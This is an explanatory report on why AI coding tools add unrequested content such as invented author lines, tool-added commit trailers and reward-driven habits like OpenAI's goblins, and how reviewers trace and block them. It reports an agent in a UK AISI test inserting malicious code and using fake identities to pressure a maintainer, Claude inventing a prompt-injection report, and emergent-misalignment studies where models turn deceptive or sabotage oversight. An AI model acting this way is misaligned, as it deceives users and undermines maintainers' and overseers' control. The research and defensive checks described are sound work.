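$$H=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions not attempted}}$$

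The figures for the two GPT-6.2 models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rest come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Google models at high effort.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
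| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The first row shows that, of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly when it could have declined. This doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are false.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model answers more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also reports a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. The published figures for both Gemini models fit a score equal to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If that is the formula, Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of all the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Opus would rank higher on accuracy alone, but Carbon scores higher, 54 to 48, when wrong answers are subtracted. Kalai and colleagues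 describe this effect of scoring.

The exact rates depend on the test. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* gives rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version with 6,000 questions. On the current version, which has 3,000 questions, Argon's rate fell to 4% while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. The large gap between the two companies' models appears in both versions, so it is more reliable than the 4% figure.

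Other tests use the term "hallucination rate" for something else. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and that OpenAI changed the figure to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 50% for the same model. OpenAI must have used different questions, a different definition or both, so a rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

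At least one prominent ranking has started to penalise guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the company's overall index, and a low hallucination rate counts for another 5%. If a model has accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$, these weights mean that one more guess raises its total only when the guess's chance of being right is above

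$$p=\frac{5}{10(1-A)+5(1-H)}$$

For Gemini 4 Carbon, this is about 58%. A model with a 5% chance of naming the right author would do better to decline. But the index still grades practical work, such as the computing tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, by whether the result passes tests.

AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions, and even in software engineering, one of its six subject areas, they don't write code. A model also has to give some kind of reply to a question, whereas a program can usually omit a line the model is unsure about. We therefore can't infer from GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% how often it would invent an author, or from Gemini 4 Argon's 4% that its file headers are accurate.

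### How goblins got into ChatGPT

Rewards can also teach a model to add things that don't fill a gap. The best-documented example is a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces through several versions of the company's models.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed. It doesn't say how common the words were before the launch, so they may still have been rare after the increase.

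The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx78$$

The word "goblin" was concentrated in the Nerdy personality, whereas a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread it more evenly. But the concentration alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because the Nerdy personality worked through a hidden instruction that told the model to be playful and to treat the world as complex and strange. Some of the goblins were probably a response to that instruction, and OpenAI accepts that it was part of the explanation.

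### From a reward to a habit

To test whether training had strengthened the habit, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

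This percentage requires at least 21 datasets, with answers mentioning the creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If either kind of answer had been equally likely to score higher, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about 1.3% of the time, and even less often with more datasets. The reward therefore probably did tend to score the creature answers higher, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much. An answer with a goblin in it may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing the goblin with a duller word and scoring the same answer again would show whether the word itself raised the score.

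The difference hardly matters for training. If playful answers score well and many of them happen to contain goblins, training will make goblins more likely.

This still didn't explain why goblins turned up for users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, so it tracked how often the creature words appeared during training with and without the instruction. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

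That is roughly what we would expect if training had made the word more likely in general. Suppose training adds the same amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of "goblin" in every setting. For a rare word, this multiplies the probability by about $e^{\delta}$. With $\delta=1$, a chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 2.7 in 1,000, and 1 in 100 becomes about 2.7 in 100. The Nerdy setting would still produce far more goblins, but the relative rise would be about the same in both settings.

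Another change in training could have raised both rates, so the parallel rise suggests but doesn't prove that the habit spread from the Nerdy training. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but it would be expensive, and OpenAI doesn't report doing it. OpenAI says only that the evidence suggests the habit spread this way.

### How the habit came back

A feedback loop followed. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. If the reward makes goblins more common in those answers, some answers that mention goblins become examples, and the next round of training teaches the model that mentioning goblins is normal.

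OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, while most mentions of frogs were appropriate. GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from these examples, but OpenAI doesn't say what share of them mentioned the overused creatures or how much they contributed to the habit.

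GPT-5.5's behaviour is better evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy personality instruction that first brought it out. OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with that personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without it.

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause of the goblins, and employees noticed them as soon as they tested the model in Codex. So the same habit appeared in a tool for writing software after a reward for one chat personality.

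OpenAI made four repairs:

- **The personality.** It retired Nerdy in March 2026, and the creatures became less common in GPT-5.4's answers.
- **The reward.** It removed the signal that favoured creature words.
- **The training data.** It filtered out examples that contained those words.
- **The instructions in Codex.** It told GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the exception, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

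The drop after March supports the link to the personality, but removing the Nerdy instruction would have reduced mentions of goblins even if the reward had played no part. The changes to the reward and the data target the cause, but OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained after them. The instruction in Codex only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI has published a command that removes that instruction for users who want the goblins back.

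### A figure of speech and a false record

The goblins are good evidence that a reward can make a model add something no user asked for, and reasonable evidence that such additions can spread beyond the setting where the reward applied. In code, for example, a reward meant to encourage thorough documentation could favour files with full headers, and the model could then add them to ten-line scripts that don't need them.

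The goblins, however, were figures of speech. Readers won't take a "little goblin" in an explanation of a bug literally, but they will probably believe the comment `# Author: Daniel Hartwell`. OpenAI's account shows that a reward can spread a style, but it contains no example of a reward spreading a false statement about who wrote a file, when, or under what licence. OpenAI also doesn't report how many creature words appeared in Codex's output or whether any were in the code itself.

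False records might be easier to prevent than goblin metaphors in one respect, because a judge that checks facts could mark them down, whereas a metaphor isn't factually wrong. But false records would be harder to notice. Users complained about ChatGPT's tone, employees laughed at the goblins, and anyone could count a word that rarely belongs in an answer. An invented author may have a different name each time, and each name looks normal. Filtering the training data would also be harder, because deleting every example with an author line would remove the true ones too. This is the same problem as with the frogs, but much bigger.

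Using models to grade answers may create more habits of this kind as developers rely on them more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often goes beyond the task and seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement. A developer could measure the effect for file headers as OpenAI did for goblins, by comparing the rewards for pairs of answers to the same task, one with an author line and one without.

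## Tracing an unrequested line to its source

A reviewer who finds `# Author: Daniel Hartwell` at the top of a new file can look for the line's source by checking whether the tool added it, removing parts of the context, repeating the request many times, and searching for the text. These tests are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, and a clear result early on can make the later ones unnecessary.

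It's best to save the session log first, because a rerun will produce different text. Copilot's cloud agent puts a permanent link to its log in every commit message, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). The Japanese technology site @IT (2026) describes Agent Trace, an open specification for linking ranges of lines to the conversation that produced them. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* advertises a Git extension that records the agent, model and prompt behind each AI-written line. These records identify the conversation but don't explain why the model wrote the line.

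If nobody knows which agent wrote a change, its style may help identify the agent. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using features such as the shape of commit messages and the share of comments. The classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, which accounts for both misses and false alarms. But it only chose among those five agents, and the researchers left for future work the case where a person submits code that an agent wrote.

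### Whether the tool added the line

A coding tool can add text after the model has finished, and experiments on the model won't explain that text. This happened in April 2026 to users of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, when their commits began to include the line `Co-authored-by: Copilot`. The line is a *commit trailer*, which appears at the end of the message for a saved change. GitHub displays anyone named in a `Co-authored-by` trailer as a co-author.

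It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that VS Code added a setting for this trailer in March, with "off" as the default. In April, Courtney Webster, a product manager, submitted a pull request that changed the default to "all", which credits Copilot for any AI involvement, including the short completions that appear as a programmer types. Dmitriy Vasyura, who works on VS Code, merged the request on 16 April.

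Microsoft announced the new default in a short entry in *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026), the release notes dated 29 April, although It's FOSS says that Microsoft gave users no notice. According to that entry, VS Code adds the credit when Copilot changes the user's files. But some developers got the credit even though they had turned off VS Code's AI features. VS Code added it after they had finished writing the commit message, so they could not delete it before committing. One developer replaced Copilot's suggested message with a handwritten one and still found Copilot credited in the project's history.

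Vasyura apologised on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, for turning the feature on without enough checking. He said some customers expect such credit and many similar tools add it. TechRadar quotes him as saying the feature should not run when AI features are off or report changes that AI did not make. He promised to restore the old default in version 1.119, and the fix also corrected the faulty detection.

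The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* reports that many users suspected Microsoft of trying to inflate Copilot's usage figures. The coverage offers no evidence of this, and a careless change to a default would look the same to people outside Microsoft.

Any user could have found the cause in a minute by editing a file by hand and committing it with AI features off. If the trailer still appeared in the saved message, no model had written it.

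In the forum thread *Cursor CLI ignores attribution config settings*, a user of Cursor, another AI coding tool, needed a few more steps to find the source. The user had turned off attribution for Cursor's command-line agent, but its commits still carried a trailer crediting Cursor. In the log, the model's own command contained no trailer, so Cursor must have added it afterwards. The same settings worked on the user's personal account, which suggested that the employer's account was the cause. Nobody had ticked "Disable attribution" in the employer's team settings, and Cursor treated the unticked box as an instruction to add the trailer, overriding the user's own settings.

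In *Agent CLI does not listen to attribution rules*, another user asked Cursor's agent to write itself a rule against the trailer, but the trailer still appeared. We would expect this if the tool adds the trailer, because it would do so even when the model follows the rule.

Other tools have the model write the credit. Seal, another coding agent, has hidden instructions for the model to end every commit message with a trailer naming Seal. Turning the setting off removes those instructions. This kind of trailer appears in the model's own command, so its source is the context.

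### Attribution settings

Each tool keeps its setting in a different place. The table draws on VelvetShark's *TIL* for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex, and the forum threads *Attribution settings not working* and *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* for Cursor.

| Tool | Credit it adds | How to turn it off | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Names the model as co-author | Set `attribution` to `false` | Versions before 2.1.281 reject this value and ignore the whole settings file |
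| Codex | Names Codex as co-author, if its Git commit feature is on | Set `commit_attribution` to an empty string | The setting does nothing while the Git commit feature is off |
| Cursor, in the editor or command line | A trailer naming Cursor | A separate setting for each | A team setting can override the user's choice |
| Cursor's cloud agents | Names the agent as author and the user as co-author | No setting when Cursor replied in the thread | Users have to edit the commit or strip the line automatically |

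Several files may set the same value. In Claude Code, an organisation's settings take precedence, followed by options for a single session, two project files and the user's own file. One command lists the files Claude Code has loaded but doesn't show which file supplied each value. Changing a setting affects only new commits, so old ones keep their trailers.

### Whether tools should credit an AI automatically

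People disagree about automatic credit even when it is accurate. In *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, PeskyPotato (2026) uses commit trailers to judge which projects to rely on or contribute to. The post notes that programs can read trailers easily, while a note in a merge request would probably get lost. In *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, a Cursor user likes seeing how the tool affects a codebase and whether it introduces bad code.

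Researchers also depend on these trailers. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories by searching the author and co-author fields for names such as Claude, Cursor and Copilot. A similar search covering late April 2026 could count commits of handwritten code made in VS Code as agent commits.

The Linux kernel's guidance asked contributors to name the model they had used. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, objected that this provides "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little useful information. He proposed the line `Assisted-by: LLM` instead, and argued in an earlier draft that reviewers would still know from it to take extra care.

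Another objection is that a commit is where a person takes responsibility for the work. PHP Boy Scout's *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit* (2026) therefore credits AI in documentation and specifications but not in commits. The Linux kernel's rules also separate credit from responsibility. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the original policy asked for an `Assisted-by` line but barred AI agents from adding `Signed-off-by`, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. By November 2026, the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page had no section on attribution but still included the ban.

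False credit causes its own problems. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* takes its title from a VS Code user who feared the trailer would make people look as if they had used an AI their employer hadn't approved.

Default settings probably affect the record more than any of these arguments do. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) studied 14,300 commits and found explicit credit in 80.5% of those linked to Claude but only 9.0% of those linked to Copilot. Claude Code adds the credit unless somebody turns it off, while VS Code had no such default during the study. That could explain much of the gap more simply than Kraishan's interpretation, which is that developers use attribution to manage how others see them. Commits with explicit credit received 23% more questions from other developers, but the tone of the comments stayed neutral. Kraishan found the commits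 by searching for the names of AI tools and related phrases, so the results don't cover developers who used AI and never mentioned it.

### Removing parts of the context

If the model wrote the line, it may have copied it from something it had just read. The quickest check is to search the saved requests for the name in the line. The search has to cover everything the agent sent to the model, which can include files the user has never opened. Since version 1.118, VS Code's agents have been able to search the text of other GitHub repositories or of a whole organisation's code. Copilot automatically adds a project's instruction file to chats and lists it among the references (GitHub, 2024). Claude Code also reads notes it saved in earlier sessions, unless the user turns this off (Anthropic, *Claude Code settings*).

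Finding the name in the context shows only that the model could have copied it. To test whether it did, the reviewer removes one item, leaves everything else unchanged, and repeats the request in new sessions. This test can fail if the name appears in two places, such as an old script and the project's Git history that both mention Daniel Hartwell, because removing either one leaves the other. Removing all the optional items first, then adding them back one at a time, is safer.

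Replacing the name is a better test than deleting the file. The reviewer could change "Daniel Hartwell" in the old script to something unusual, such as "Tobiah Quenby", and run the request again. If the model now writes "Tobiah Quenby", it is copying from that script. Deleting the script also removes an example of a file with a header, so the model might stop writing headers even if the name had come from somewhere else.

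Hidden instructions are harder to remove. Codex lets users replace its built-in instructions with their own file and limit how much of a project's guidance it loads. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's system prompt, though a researcher can intercept the agent's requests, as Paixão and colleagues did. A researcher can also send the user's request and files to the model without the agent. If the author line disappears, something the agent added was probably responsible, but this test removes all the agent's instructions and tools at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

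### Fifty runs of the same request

A single rerun is weak evidence because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Suppose the reviewer sends the weather request 50 times, each time in a new session with the same version of the model. These made-up results would point to different sources:

| Result | Most likely source | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| One real person's name in 45 runs, with no names in the context | An association stored in training | Ask for unrelated programs and see whether the name disappears |
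| 50 different names | A header template that the model fills by guessing | Check whether the rest of the header stays the same |
| One name in 45 runs with an old script in the context, and in none without it | Copying from that script | Change the name in the script |

In the first case, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 79% to 96%. The name is clearly the model's usual choice, but this doesn't prove that the model learned it from a particular person's files. Irregular got the same made-up password in 18 of 50 runs, so a model can repeat its own inventions. A link to a particular person is more convincing if that person has published similar code. If no Daniel Hartwell has ever written about weather data, the name may just be the model's most probable guess.

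Fifty different names would make a stored name much less likely. If the model chose among $K$ equally likely names, the probability of 50 runs without a repeat would be about

$$P(\text{no repeat})\approx e^{-50\times49/(2K)}$$

For $K=400$, this is about 5%. The model must therefore be choosing from at least several hundred names, none of which it uses often.

A line that never appears in 50 independent runs could still have a true rate of about 6%. If the line appears with probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in 50 runs is $(1-p)^{50}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is 0.058. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

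This also limits the removal test. If the name appeared in only 2% of runs before the reviewer removed a file, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in the next 50 runs, even if the file had nothing to do with it.

This arithmetic applies only if the runs vary. With the randomness setting at zero, 50 runs may produce nearly the same file, and the reviewer would learn little more than from one run. The reviewer should also leave out the original file, because its author line was the reason for the test.

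Repeating one request can't show whether an unrequested line comes from a stored association or from a habit that training rewarded, because both can produce the line even when the context is empty. A researcher with an open model can give the same half-written file to versions saved before and after post-training. If only the later version adds an author line, post-training probably strengthened the habit. To test whether an irrelevant cue in the context led to the line, a reviewer can change the cue and keep the task the same.

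### Searching for the text

A search can show whether the name or passage existed before the model wrote it. The best place to look is the model's own training data, but few developers publish theirs. When the data is available, a program can index it by sorting every position by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. Each step of a search halves the part left to check, so searching a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, uses such an index to find passages in its OLMo models' answers that appear word for word in the models' training data.

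For most commercial models, outsiders have to search public code instead. The Stack v3 is one large collection, but a model may have trained on files outside it, and the redacted version may omit an author's email address.

Copilot does a narrower search automatically. Its code referencing feature compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of public repositories on GitHub. If the user allows suggestions that match public code, Copilot records the addresses of the matching files and any licence it finds. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

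If this search finds nothing, the line could still have come from training data. The author line in the weather script is only 25 characters long, so a 150-character comparison depends mostly on the code around it. A model could reproduce a name from an old file above new code, and the combination would match nothing.

The index also leaves out private repositories and code published outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can miss recent files and files deleted before the last refresh. Copilot doesn't check suggestions that the user has edited. A text search also misses functional copies, which behave like the original but are written differently.

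A match can also mislead if the text is common or the file is newer than the model's training data. Even if neither is true, the model might have learned the name from another copy. Settling that would require a version of the model trained without the file, as in tests of counterfactual memorisation, and few people outside the developer could make one.

### Checks before merging

A team can stop a false author line from entering its project without knowing where the line came from. *Claude Code Git* (Dubey, 2026) draws on experience at a company that uses Claude Code every day to maintain more than 100 WordPress plugins and themes. After several incidents, including AI trailers on a public repository, Dubey concluded that a team's rules belong in hooks, settings and written files. A *hook* is a small program that runs automatically at a set point, such as when Git saves a commit, and can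 block the action even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

The table shows how three checks apply to the kinds of line in the weather script. A registry lookup would catch the missing package unless someone had registered its name.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Header check, which compares new headers with the project's contributors, licence and dates | Daniel Hartwell, the 2021 date and an unexpected licence | A contributor's name on a file that person didn't write |
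| Credential scan, which looks for known key formats or random-looking strings | Most keys in a known format | Weak defaults such as `supersecretkey`, and keys in unfamiliar formats |
| Instruction to the model, such as "Do not add author names or change existing headers" | Any line that it mentions, if the model follows it | Lines that the tool adds |

A simple header check would probably have passed Mark Shinwell's name in the OCaml pull request, because some of the project's files already named him. A stricter check could require every new author name to match the person submitting the change, but it would also block legitimate copies of other people's code. Nobody seems to have published how many false headers either check stops.

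Credential scanners have to balance misses against false alarms. The weather script's key has no distinctive beginning, so a scanner that looks only for known formats would miss it. Flagging every random-looking string would catch it, along with many harmless identifiers. *WildCode Revisited* found that many false alarms remain even after filtering out placeholders. A team can also keep its own keys out of the model's context. Anthropic's example settings for Claude Code stop it from reading the files where projects usually store secrets, but they wouldn't stop a model from making up a key or reproducing one from its training data.

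The effects of instructions have been measured best, though not for author lines. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, naming the service to keep prevented more replacements than telling the model not to change it. This suggests that "Use the header in `template.py` and leave the author field blank" would work better than a general ban on unrequested content. A team can test its own wording by running the same 50 requests with and without it.

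The timing of a check also affects what it finds. Someone reading the message in VS Code's commit window would have missed the Copilot trailer, because VS Code hadn't added it yet. A check on the server after the developer uploaded the commit would have found it.

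## Harmless habit or safety concern

Header checks and credential scans take time to set up and sometimes block good code. Whether a team should use them depends on how much harm unprompted content does, and there is a reasonable case on each side.

### The case that it is harmless

Python ignores comments, so a line such as `# Author: Daniel Hartwell` can't delete a file or leak data. Wrong headers are also much older than language models. Programmers have always started new files by copying old ones, and some forget to change the name or licence at the top. This has caused most projects little trouble.

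The measured rates are mostly low. GitHub found about one real quotation in 11,000 Copilot suggestions, models replaced the user's chosen service in 2% of responses, and six models invented no packages in 189 everyday Python tasks. There seems to be no published rate for invented author names in ordinary work, but people who use these tools daily would probably complain if one appeared in one file out of ten.

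Many of the more serious additions are easy to detect. An unregistered package or a made-up key for an outside service usually causes an error as soon as the program runs. Human reviewers have also caught much more serious additions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. According to AISI's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the maintainer caught the code and rejected it.

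A model can also add unprompted content without having a goal. If it inserts unknown author names out of habit or as a guess, it has no reason to start hiding them elsewhere when a team blocks them, so the team can treat the problem like any other recurring bug.

### The case for concern

Attackers can exploit some additions that run without errors, even if the model had no bad intention. A web application that uses `supersecretkey` as its signing key works normally, and an install command for an invented package works once an attacker has registered the name.

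Lines that don't run can still serve as records of authorship. Mark Shinwell's name in the OCaml pull request raised a question about who owned the code, and Joshua Rogers couldn't get a stranger's name removed from the history of his own fix. Licence scanners and coding agents also read file headers, and an agent that opens a file with a false author may copy the name into many of the files it writes later.

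People also act on things a model has made up about its own work. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the developer therealjhuber describes Claude reporting that someone had tried to slip it a malicious instruction. Claude asked how to proceed, and the developer chose to investigate. When the developer later asked whether the attack was real, Claude searched the files, found nothing and admitted inventing it. This is a single anecdote, but a busy person could easily believe such a report.

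Reviewers also miss things. Joel Reymont spent several days reviewing his OCaml code without questioning the header, and participants in the study of replaced services voted the altered programs acceptable 87% of the time. The maintainer in AISI's test is weak evidence that review works in general, because unfamiliar accounts pressing for approval give a reviewer a reason to look closely, and an ordinary English name in a comment doesn't. We also hear mostly about the cases that somebody caught.

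### How small rates add up

Suppose a company has 1,000 programmers, and each adds four generated files to its projects on each of 250 working days. That is a million files a year. Suppose also that one file in 1,000 has a false author line, one in 10,000 has a guessable signing key, and review and automatic checks stop 90% of both. If $N$ is the number of files, $p$ the rate and $c$ the share caught, the number that gets through is

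$$N\,p\,(1-c)$$

or 100 false author lines and 10 guessable keys a year. All of these numbers are invented, and the result is only as good as they are.

If one in 1,000 generated files has a false author line, the chance of at least one in a project with 2,000 generated files is $1-0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%. If checks remove 90% of these lines, the chance falls to about 18%. Both figures assume that false lines occur independently across files, but an agent that copies a header from one file will tend to copy it into many. False lines therefore probably affect fewer projects than these figures suggest, with more in each affected project.

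Large volumes also multiply ordinary bugs. If a company generates a million files a year and one in 50 contains a bug that reaches users, it has 20,000 such bugs a year, and 100 false author lines add little to the problem. Volume is a better argument for concern when the unprompted additions are identical. Ordinary bugs mostly differ from program to program, so an attacker has to find each one separately. But a thousand applications with the same signing key share one weakness, as do users of five different models that all suggest the same invented package.

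### Three questions about a line

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all these additions as one problem. It helps to ask whether each one runs, whether anyone relies on it as a record, and whether it reveals a tendency that also affects the model's behaviour in unrelated situations.

| Addition | Does it run? | Does anyone rely on it as a record? | Does it reveal a wider disposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
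| A goblin in an explanation | No | No | A habit of style, which seems to have spread beyond the personality that OpenAI rewarded for it |
| An invented author or licence | No | Yes: maintainers, lawyers, scanners and other agents | No evidence that it does |
| An invented package | Yes, if someone has registered the name | Sometimes, when other projects list it | A tendency to guess |
| A guessable signing key | Yes | Rarely | A tendency to repeat common strings |
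| A replaced service | Yes | Rarely | Perhaps a preference for certain companies |
| An invented approval from the user | The agent may act on it | Yes, including the agent itself | Unknown |

Anyone can answer the first two questions by looking at the line and where it will go. The answers also help reviewers decide how to check it. Code that runs needs tests and scanners, a record needs review by somebody who knows the facts, and a line that is neither can usually wait.

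The third question is much harder, because one line can't show how a model behaves elsewhere. CrowdStrike suggested that a wider disposition might explain DeepSeek-R1's insecure code. It drew on the idea of emergent misalignment, which is better supported than CrowdStrike's own finding.

### Training a model to write insecure code

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a Python task and the assistant wrote code with a security hole without mentioning it.

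They then asked the trained model questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make money quickly. Some answers recommended crimes, praised dictators or gave dangerous medical advice. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The researchers had picked the eight because the answers to them were interesting, so 6% is the better guide to how widely the behaviour spread.

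*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, describes two control groups. One model trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another trained on exactly the same insecure code, but the requests asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither model became broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which depended on whether the user had asked for insecure code.

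### How well the result has held up

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (June 2025), reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance produced it more strongly than training on insecure code did. The results were milder when training resembled real development. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

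The effect varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both attempts. Three others showed this difference in one attempt.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight smaller open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, the models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. The study found no clear link between size and misalignment. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's results, because none of the eight models was as big as the two they found consistently affected. The leading commercial models are probably above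 that size.

A score of zero on eight questions can also hide changes elsewhere. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. If a model showed one of them at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, they report

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

which is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. For insecure code, $\Delta$ was 0.18 for discrimination. A model that started at 10% would end at about 26%. They trained each model only once on each dataset, and the models also became less coherent on average, so some of the differences may come from chance or from general damage.

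Later tests have given less support to the control in which users requested the insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on such requests and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they surrounded the questions with text like that in the training requests, including a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with nearly zero for models trained on secure code. For GPT-4o trained on requested insecure code, the figure was only 0.3%. Requesting the insecure code in the training data may therefore make misalignment depend on a cue rather than remove it, at least in some models.

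Nadaf found no protective effect from requesting the insecure code in a model with 14 billion parameters. After training on unrequested insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on requested insecure code. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code was unrequested, but the finished models' answers did not show that difference.

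Researchers also disagree about how lasting the change is. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with 200 examples of good behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery but attributed most of the recovery to differences in the length of the training answers. It concluded that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied.

### The persona account

*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), offers one explanation of why training a model on bad code can change its advice about money. In their account, a model learns to imitate many characters in its first stage of training, because predicting text well requires some idea of who wrote it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. Each training example is evidence about that character, so training makes the assistant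 more like the sort of person who would give that answer to that request.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a simplified version of this. If $P(k)$ is the weight on character $k$ before an example with request $x$ and answer $y$, the weight afterwards is

$$P(k\mid x,y)\propto P(k)\,P(y\mid x,k)$$

Suppose there are only three characters, with made-up probabilities of writing insecure code when nobody asked for it:

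| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing the code | Weight after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 90% | 2% | 35% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 30% | 53% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 60% | 12% |

After ten such examples, the saboteur would have about 99% of the weight. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the weights would barely change. That matches the result of the original control. The effect is less complete in real training, where GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most questions after 6,000 examples.

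Evidence from inside the models gives the account some support. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active after the bad training and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the models that had received the bad training. Nadaf found a similar structure in the 14-billion-parameter model before any bad training. Blocking it throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random structure of the same size made no difference. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have done more than stop misalignment from spreading.

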